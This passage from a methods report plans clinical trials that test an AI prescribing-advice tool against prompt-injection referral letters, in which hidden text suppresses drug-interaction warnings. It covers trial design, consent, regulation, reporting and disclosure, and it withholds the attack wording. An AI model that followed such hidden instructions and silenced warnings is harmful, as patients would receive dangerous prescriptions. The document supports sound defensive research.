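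### Software that changes during the trial

The supplier of a language model can change it at any time during a clinical trial, which may run for months. Penda designed AI Consult so that staff could easily substitute another model, and Korom and colleagues report that Penda's teams kept revising the tool during the first part of their study. The later trial's report lists a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrollment began on 22 April, so either the earliest patients had a different release or the date is imprecise. A change of release probably matters little when comparing the tool with no tool, but even a small change in a model could make an attack start or stop working.

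Pooling results from different versions of the tool can give an overall rate that describes none of them. For example, if the attack success rate is 30% for the first 60% of the trial and 10% after an update, the overall rate is 22%.

Freezing the software is the simplest solution, but it is not always possible or safe. The supplier may withdraw the old version or discover a weakness that endangers real patients. Investigators should install an urgent security fix even if it disrupts the trial. The protocol can sort changes in advance into those that need no action, those that need new attack tests, and those that end one phase of the trial and begin another.

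When the software changes, both arms should get the change on the same day. Clinicians in both arms then always use the same underlying model, which keeps the comparison fair within each period between changes. The record of every encounter should include the versions of the model, its instructions and the defense, so that analysts can estimate the effect separately for each period.

A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection. The defense might appear to work only because the supplier improved the model in the same month. Clinicians' behavior can also change over time. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during their study, which they interpret as clinicians learning to avoid errors before the tool flagged them.

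After each update, testers can rerun a fixed set of letters on a copy of the tool. This will reveal large changes but may miss moderate ones. With 300 different letters for each version, the test has 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to about 41%. Using the same letters on both versions makes the test more sensitive, because each letter serves as its own comparison. Testers also need time to look for new attacks, since an update that blocks the old letters may have created a different weakness. Daily runs of a few standard cases would help catch unannounced changes by the supplier.

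### Spillover between clinicians

Spillover occurs when the treatment given to one group affects another. In a combined trial, a clinician who discovers an altered letter may warn a colleague in the other arm. Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out such exchanges because clinicians from both arms worked in the same clinics. They expected any spillover to make the two arms look more alike.

If control clinicians pick up some of the benefit, the measured difference between the arms will probably shrink. If they gain 20% of the effect, the difference shrinks by 20%, and the trial needs 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many participants, which raises the 26,100 patients per arm to about 40,800. Spillover can also hide harm. If false alarms from the defended version lead clinicians throughout the clinic to ignore alerts, patients in both arms will suffer, and the comparison between the arms may not detect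 it.

Randomizing whole clinics prevents most spillover but makes the clusters much larger. The Kenyan clinics enrolled about 600 patients each. With a within-clinic correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 7, and each arm would need roughly 97,000 patients from 160 clinics. Randomizing clinicians and measuring the spillover would require fewer patients, unless spillover is severe or the attack affects a whole clinic at once.

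Access errors also mix the groups, and the analysis should normally keep the affected patients in the group to which the trial assigned their clinician. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 254 encounters from their primary analysis because of possible mistakes about who had used the tool. At a 2% failure rate, those encounters would include about five failures, too few to change the result much.

**Measuring spillover with two layers of randomization**

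In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured spillover in an experiment at a public hospital in China. The patients used the AI, a chatbot that discussed their symptoms with them before an appointment. The researchers randomly assigned 117 physicians to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group, then gave chatbot access to a random half of the exposed physicians' appointments and to none of the unexposed physicians' appointments.

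| Group | Physician | Chatbot access | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the treatment and control groups gives the direct effect of access among patients of the same physicians. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points. Comparing the control and unexposed groups measures spillover. Neither group had access, so a difference would mean that physicians had changed how they treated all their patients after seeing some who had used the chatbot. The researchers found no statistically significant difference.

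Exposure was low, however. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access, or about 9% of all the exposed physicians' visits in the analysis. The share of all the patients these physicians saw was lower still, because the experiment excluded people who came without an online appointment. Exposed physicians did seem to notice more AI use, since they guessed that 25% of their patients had used it, compared with 16% among unexposed physicians. The result is good evidence against large spillovers at this level of use over one month. It provides little evidence about a tool that clinicians use themselves in every consultation, because they can learn from it directly.

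Low use also weakens the main comparison. If only 17% of a group uses a tool, the average effect in the group is about 17% of the effect on users, and the trial needs roughly 34 times as many participants as it would if everyone used it. A defense that clinicians can switch off could have the same problem.

**Adapting the design to the referral-letter attack**

Investigators could use the same two layers with simulated patients. They would first randomly assign clinicians to an exposed or unexposed group. Exposed clinicians would get altered letters in a random half of their cases and clean letters in the rest, while unexposed clinicians would get only clean letters. Comparing attacked and clean cases among exposed clinicians gives the direct effect of the attack. Comparing clean cases between the two groups shows whether experiencing attacks changes how clinicians respond to sound advice.

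Suppose unexposed clinicians follow 88% of correct warnings and exposed clinicians follow 80%. The attacks have then reduced clinicians' trust in the tool, and patients could suffer even in cases that nobody attacked. With 20 clean cases per clinician and a within-clinician correlation of 0.1, detecting this difference takes 48 clinicians in each group. Detecting the direct effect usually takes fewer clinicians, because each exposed clinician serves as their own comparison.

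A finding of no spillover is useful only if the confidence interval rules out an effect large enough to matter. If the interval for the change in trust ran from a 2-point gain to a 12-point loss, the investigators could not assume that an attack harms only the patients it targets.

The design can't detect effects that reach everyone. If exposed clinicians warn their unexposed colleagues, both groups change and the comparison understates the spillover. Chen and colleagues considered this unlikely in their hospital, where physicians worked in separate rooms and had not been told about the experiment. But clinicians who discover an attack have a strong reason to tell others. Investigators could place the two groups in different clinics, or include a few distant clinics where no attacks take place.

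## Permission, consent and reporting

Before a combined trial starts, an ethics committee must decide who the trial's research subjects are, what risks they may face and what the investigators may hide from them. The trial may also need a regulator's permission if the AI tool legally counts as a medical device.

### Who the research subjects are

The Common Rule, the US regulations for federally funded research on people, defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information, by intervening or interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. When a clinician in a study prescribes for an invented patient, the human subject is therefore the clinician rather than the patient.

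| Arrangement | Research subjects | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored records | Patients, if investigators can identify them | Often a waiver, since treatment is over |
| Copy of the system with fictitious patients | Clinicians and other staff | From staff |
| Shadow mode | Patients whose live records the tool reads | From patients, or a waiver |
| Planted cases | All staff whose responses the investigators record | From staff, who agree to fictitious cases |
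| Intercepted live attack | Patients and staff | From both |

Planted cases can also affect people who are not subjects, such as a real patient who waits while the clinician deals with a fictitious one. The Common Rule's approval criteria concern risks to subjects, so a committee might overlook that wait. The protocol should describe it and the safeguards that limit it.

Hospitals can run security drills without ethics review. A drill becomes research under the Common Rule when it is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A randomized comparison of two versions of a tool fits that definition even if the hospital calls it a drill.

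### Acceptable risk and waivers of consent

Research is "minimal risk" under the Common Rule if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A committee may waive consent only if the study meets these conditions:

- It involves no more than minimal risk.
- The investigators could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable information, they could not practicably do it without identifying people.
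- The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- The subjects receive relevant information afterward, where appropriate.

FDA has allowed similar waivers for device studies since January 2024.

A shadow-mode study could meet all five conditions. Patients' care stays the same, apart from an occasional call from the pharmacist who reviews severe warnings. Seeking consent from every patient whose letter the tool reads may be impracticable. A study in which clinicians treat real patients using advice altered by an attack fails the first condition, because deliberately altered prescribing advice is not an ordinary risk of daily life or of a routine examination.

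### Deceiving clinicians

Clinicians can agree in advance to some deception, as the radiologists did in the study with planted mammograms. In the referral-letter trial, the investigators could add to the consent form that they will not reveal the study's full purpose until the end.

A false account of the purpose, like the workflow story in the German patient-monitor simulation, is harder to justify. A committee should approve one only if telling participants the real purpose would spoil the measurement, the risk is minimal, and the investigators are not hiding anything that would lead a reasonable clinician to refuse. At the debriefing, the investigators should also offer to delete the participant's data.

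The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless behavioral studies of adults from most of its requirements. If such a study deceives participants about its purpose, the exemption applies only to those who agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled. The exemption also does not apply if investigators have reason to think participants will find the study offensive or embarrassing. Physicians who learn that they prescribed a dangerous combination may well be embarrassed, so investigators should ask the committee to decide whether the exemption applies.

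Clinicians may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer supports. Someone other than their manager should therefore ask for consent, and managers should see only group results. A lawyer in an unrelated malpractice case could also seek the study's record of who prescribed trimethoprim to a patient on methotrexate. In the US, investigators can seek a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally protects identifiable research data from forced disclosure in court.

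### Should real patients' care face a simulated attack?

The first argument for using real patients is realism. A real patient may mention taking methotrexate without being asked, and a clinician who has known the patient for ten years may remember it. Actors and written records reproduce this poorly. Clinics that already use a vulnerable tool also expose their patients to attacks, usually without telling them. A trial could protect many more people than it puts at risk.

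The expected harm can also look small. In the earlier invented example, an attempted attack has a 3% chance of harming the patient. Suppose a later check misses one dangerous prescription in 1,000. The expected harm is then 3 per 100,000 attacked patients, and a trial with 500 attacked patients would have about a 1.5% chance of harming anyone.

That figure depends on how often the check fails. If it misses one dangerous prescription in 100, the chance of harming someone rises to about 14%, and the investigators may not know the true failure rate until they have run thousands of tests. The attack also offers the patient no medical benefit, and investigators can answer most of the same questions with planted cases.

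Asking a patient with an infection to consent to such a risk differs from asking healthy volunteers in early drug trials, because the patient needs the clinician's advice that day and the volunteers are not seeking treatment. A patient who understands the study may also question the prescription, which would change the behavior the investigators want to measure.

A first trial should therefore not let advice from a system under attack reach anyone treating a real patient. If the clinician sees only advice from a copy that is not under attack, the main remaining risk is a technical failure. A committee could reasonably judge that arrangement much as it would judge shadow mode.

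### US rules on devices

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains that the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
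2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that analyzes mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device. The referral-letter tool analyzes text and might meet all four criteria if it explains its warnings well enough for clinicians to check them.

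*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the version of this guidance that FDA issued on 6 January. In that version, FDA said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also treated heavy automation and time-critical decisions as reasons a clinician might be unable to review advice independently. For example, FDA would not enforce the rules against a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but would require review if the tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours. FDA replaced this version after 23 days, so investigators should confirm these points in the current text.

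The fourth criterion offers little protection against the referral-letter attack. Clinicians can review the reasons for a warning that appears on the screen, but if hidden text suppresses the warning, they have nothing to review. The tool could therefore be vulnerable to this attack and still fall outside FDA's device rules.

**Security duties under section 524B**

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. According to FDA, a manufacturer that applies to sell one must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also make updates available, provide a list of the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

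The duties in section 524B apply to five kinds of marketing application. An investigational device exemption, which permits a clinical study of a device that FDA has not authorized for sale, is not one of them, so section 524B does not require a manufacturer to meet these duties before a trial begins.

**What FDA recommends for trials**

For investigational devices, FDA recommends a shorter set of security documents. These include a list of software components, information about connectivity, and diagrams that show how the device connects to other systems, how it receives updates and how one attack could harm several patients. FDA also recommends including cybersecurity risks in the consent form.

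FDA puts a threat model and security test results in a separate category, "could be helpful to submit, but not specifically recommended". A manufacturer could therefore follow every recommendation and begin a clinical trial without showing FDA any security test results. FDA says it wants to balance innovation and security during trials, and warns that it may still raise security questions after approving a trial. Investigators running a combined trial should submit both documents anyway, because the attack is part of what they are studying.

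A device trial can go ahead without an application to FDA if the device does not pose a significant risk and an ethics committee approves the trial, although other rules still apply. A tool that poses no significant risk in ordinary use might pose one when investigators attack it near real patients, so the committee should assess the trial with the attack included.

The consent form should distinguish the everyday risk of a real attack from what the investigators do. For a shadow-mode trial it could read: "Someone could tamper with the software your clinic uses, which could lead to wrong advice or expose your records. We will test attacks on a separate copy. Your clinician will not see advice that we have altered."

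### EU rules on devices and AI

EU law has no equivalent of the four-part US exclusion. In 2017, in a case brought by the trade association Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The ruling concerned an older law, but its description of the software closely matches the referral-letter tool.

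The EU's current Medical Device Regulation defines a clinical investigation as a systematic study involving human subjects that assesses a device's safety or performance. The study cannot go ahead if the ethics committee gives a negative opinion. Depending on the device and the purpose of the study, the sponsor may also have to notify the national authority or get its authorization. Subjects must give informed consent, except in some emergencies. The regulation has no general consent waiver for minimal-risk research, so a shadow-mode design that qualifies for a waiver in the US may need a different approach in the EU.

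**Article 15 and the new dates**

Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions usually falls into a device class that requires assessment by an independent body, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorized people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must have measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

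These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The amendment came into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

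The Commission may also limit some AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Medical device manufacturers could therefore meet some security requirements through the Medical Device Regulation alone. That regulation already requires them to consider information security when developing software and to protect it against unauthorized access, so medical software is still subject to security duties during the delay.

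**Testing in real-world conditions**

The AI Act exempts research and testing done before an AI system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) confirms. Attacks on a laboratory copy of an unreleased tool would be exempt, but a trial of the tool in a working clinic would not.

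Article 60 of the EU AI Act originally set out a procedure for real-world testing of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education, and left product testing to other laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the procedure to more products, including medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the extended rules. A new Article 60a covers products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, but the original Act listed medical devices in Section A. Investigators should check both articles and the current annex, and still follow the rules for clinical investigations.

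If Article 60 applies, the trial would need consent and a testing plan approved by a national authority, and people would have to be able to disregard or reverse the system's recommendations. Testing would be limited to six months, with one possible extension of six months, so a year of planted cases would leave no time for a run-in.

### Do regulators require adversarial testing?

A common claim is that they don't. It is too broad, because it combines three separate duties.

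| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| To be secure | Yes, for cyber devices under section 524B | Yes, under the Medical Device Regulation now and Article 15 later |
| To test security | General duty to verify and validate the design; FDA recommends specific attack tests | Software validation now; testing against Article 15 once high-risk duties apply |
| To measure patient outcomes under attack | No general duty | No general duty |

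In the US, FDA recommends that manufacturers consider tests with malformed inputs, tests that combine several weaknesses, and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. FDA says that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, but a manufacturer that skips the tests risks being refused clearance. In FDA's example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to resist a newly identified threat. FDA could ask for more test data and would probably refuse to clear the software if the data were inadequate.

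The only explicit requirement for adversarial testing in EU law is Article 55 of the AI Act. It applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The developer of the model behind the referral-letter tool might have to do such testing, but it would be aimed at large-scale dangers and need not include a prescribing tool that reads letters.

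Article 9 of the Act more closely describes what the tool's manufacturer will have to do. It requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including the security requirements in Article 15. It does not specify which attacks to test, how many attempts to make or what skills the testers need.

Neither jurisdiction generally requires a trial that measures clinical outcomes during an attack. The Medical Device Regulation calls for clinical evidence under "the normal conditions of the intended use", which does not naturally include sabotage. The claim would therefore be accurate if it referred to clinical outcomes during an attack.

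### What reporting guidelines already cover

Two linked checklists cover randomized trials of AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPIRIT-AI for the protocol. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI for the finished report. The groups surveyed 103 experts and other stakeholders, then held a 31-person meeting and kept only the items that at least 80% of those voting supported.

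SPIRIT-AI has 15 AI items and CONSORT-AI has 14. Four of the subjects they cover matter particularly for a combined trial:

- **Software version:** Investigators name the version. The trial report should also state whether it changed during the trial, and what changed.
- **Input data:** They explain how they obtained and selected the data, and what they did when data were missing or of poor quality.
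- **Human use:** They describe the skills users needed and how the output contributed to decisions.
- **Performance errors:** They report any analysis of errors and how they found them, or justify not having done one.

Neither checklist has an AI item on deliberate attack, although the experts discussed the danger that invisible changes to a medical image could completely alter the software's diagnosis. Liu and colleagues define a performance error as a failure to perform as expected and let investigators decide what counts. A trial could therefore report successful attacks as performance errors, but it could also comply without ever looking for attacks.

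The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) covers small, early clinical studies of AI decision support and emphasizes how people use the software. Investigators report changes to the system during the study, how often users agreed with its recommendations, and significant errors with their causes and possible effects on patients. The guideline suits a pilot of the referral-letter trial, but it does not require investigators to report an attack budget or the number of failed attacks.

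SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI supplement two general checklists, SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010, both of which were updated in April 2025. Investigators should use the 2025 editions and add the AI items, which are numbered to match the older editions. They should also check the EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines for newer versions of SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI.

### What a combined trial should add

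The examples in the table are invented.

| Extra item | Example for the referral-letter trial |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider sends letters but cannot log in; theft of records is excluded |
| Attack budget | Two testers, independent of the manufacturer, with 40 hours and 2,000 attempts per version |
| Defenses | A filter for hidden text, with its version and settings; pharmacists check every prescription |
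| All attempts | 400 different letters, each run five times; 36 suppressed the warning at least once and 364 never did |
| Selection | The investigators chose 10 of the 36 for use with clinicians, by a rule set in advance |
| Detection | Staff reported 6 of 40 planted letters before prescribing and 3 afterward; 31 went unnoticed |

The failed attempts are as important as the successful ones, because readers could not calculate a success rate from the 36 working letters alone. The selection rule also matters, because investigators who chose the ten most convincing letters would measure a different danger from those who chose ten at random.

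The FDA recommends that penetration-test reports describe the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. Investigators can use this list to report the laboratory stage and add the clinical results.

Clinicians and attackers could learn too much from a public trial registration. Investigators can publicly register the general type of attack, the endpoints and the groups, and keep the letters in a restricted appendix. The general SPIRIT checklist similarly calls for putting randomization details that would make the next assignment predictable in a document that recruiters cannot see.

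Investigators can still prove later that they did not change the letters. When they register the trial, they publish a cryptographic hash of the appendix, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one character would produce a different code. Once they release the appendix, anyone can compute its code and compare it with the registered one.

### Publishing without exposing an unrepaired weakness

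Testers who find a way to suppress the tool's warnings should tell its manufacturer first. They should use a secure channel to send the software version, the steps that reproduce the failure and its likely effect on patients. If the fault lies in another company's language model, they should also send the report to that company, because other medical tools may use the same model.

Section 524B requires manufacturers of cyber devices to plan for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder and the manufacturer agree on when to release the details. FDA says the plan could cover weaknesses that outside researchers find. Manufacturers must also release fixes, as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks and in regular updates for less urgent ones. Section 524B does not impose these duties on suppliers of tools outside the device definition,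 so investigators should agree on a disclosure procedure with those suppliers before the trial.

Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. This is a reasonable starting point for a medical tool, but a fix protects nobody until clinics install it. The agreement could allow extra time if the manufacturer is making progress, and it should set a final date for publication because a complete fix for prompt injection may never arrive.

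If the weakness endangers patients now, the investigators should immediately tell the affected clinics and the regulator, with enough detail to switch off the vulnerable function. They can do this without circulating the working letter.

The investigators' first paper can describe the threat model in general terms and report the number of attempts, the harmful-decision rates and how well the defense performed. It can withhold the exact wording of the attacks, the hiding technique and the filter settings until clinics have installed the repair. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* provides a precedent with its redacted examples.

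Independent reviewers need full access to the letters, because readers who cannot see them must rely on the reviewers to confirm that the letters were realistic and that the testers tried equally hard against both versions. At least one security expert and one clinician with no ties to the manufacturer should examine every letter, including those that failed. They could work on a secure computer that blocks file copying, and rerun a random sample of the attacks. The paper should state what the reviewers checked and whether they got the same results.

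The manufacturer should have time to comment and repair the tool, but no veto over publication. SPIRIT-AI includes the general SPIRIT checklist's items on sponsors' authority over the report, contracts that restrict access to data, and limits on publication. Under these items, the protocol should disclose any agreement to delay publishing technical details and state when the delay ends.
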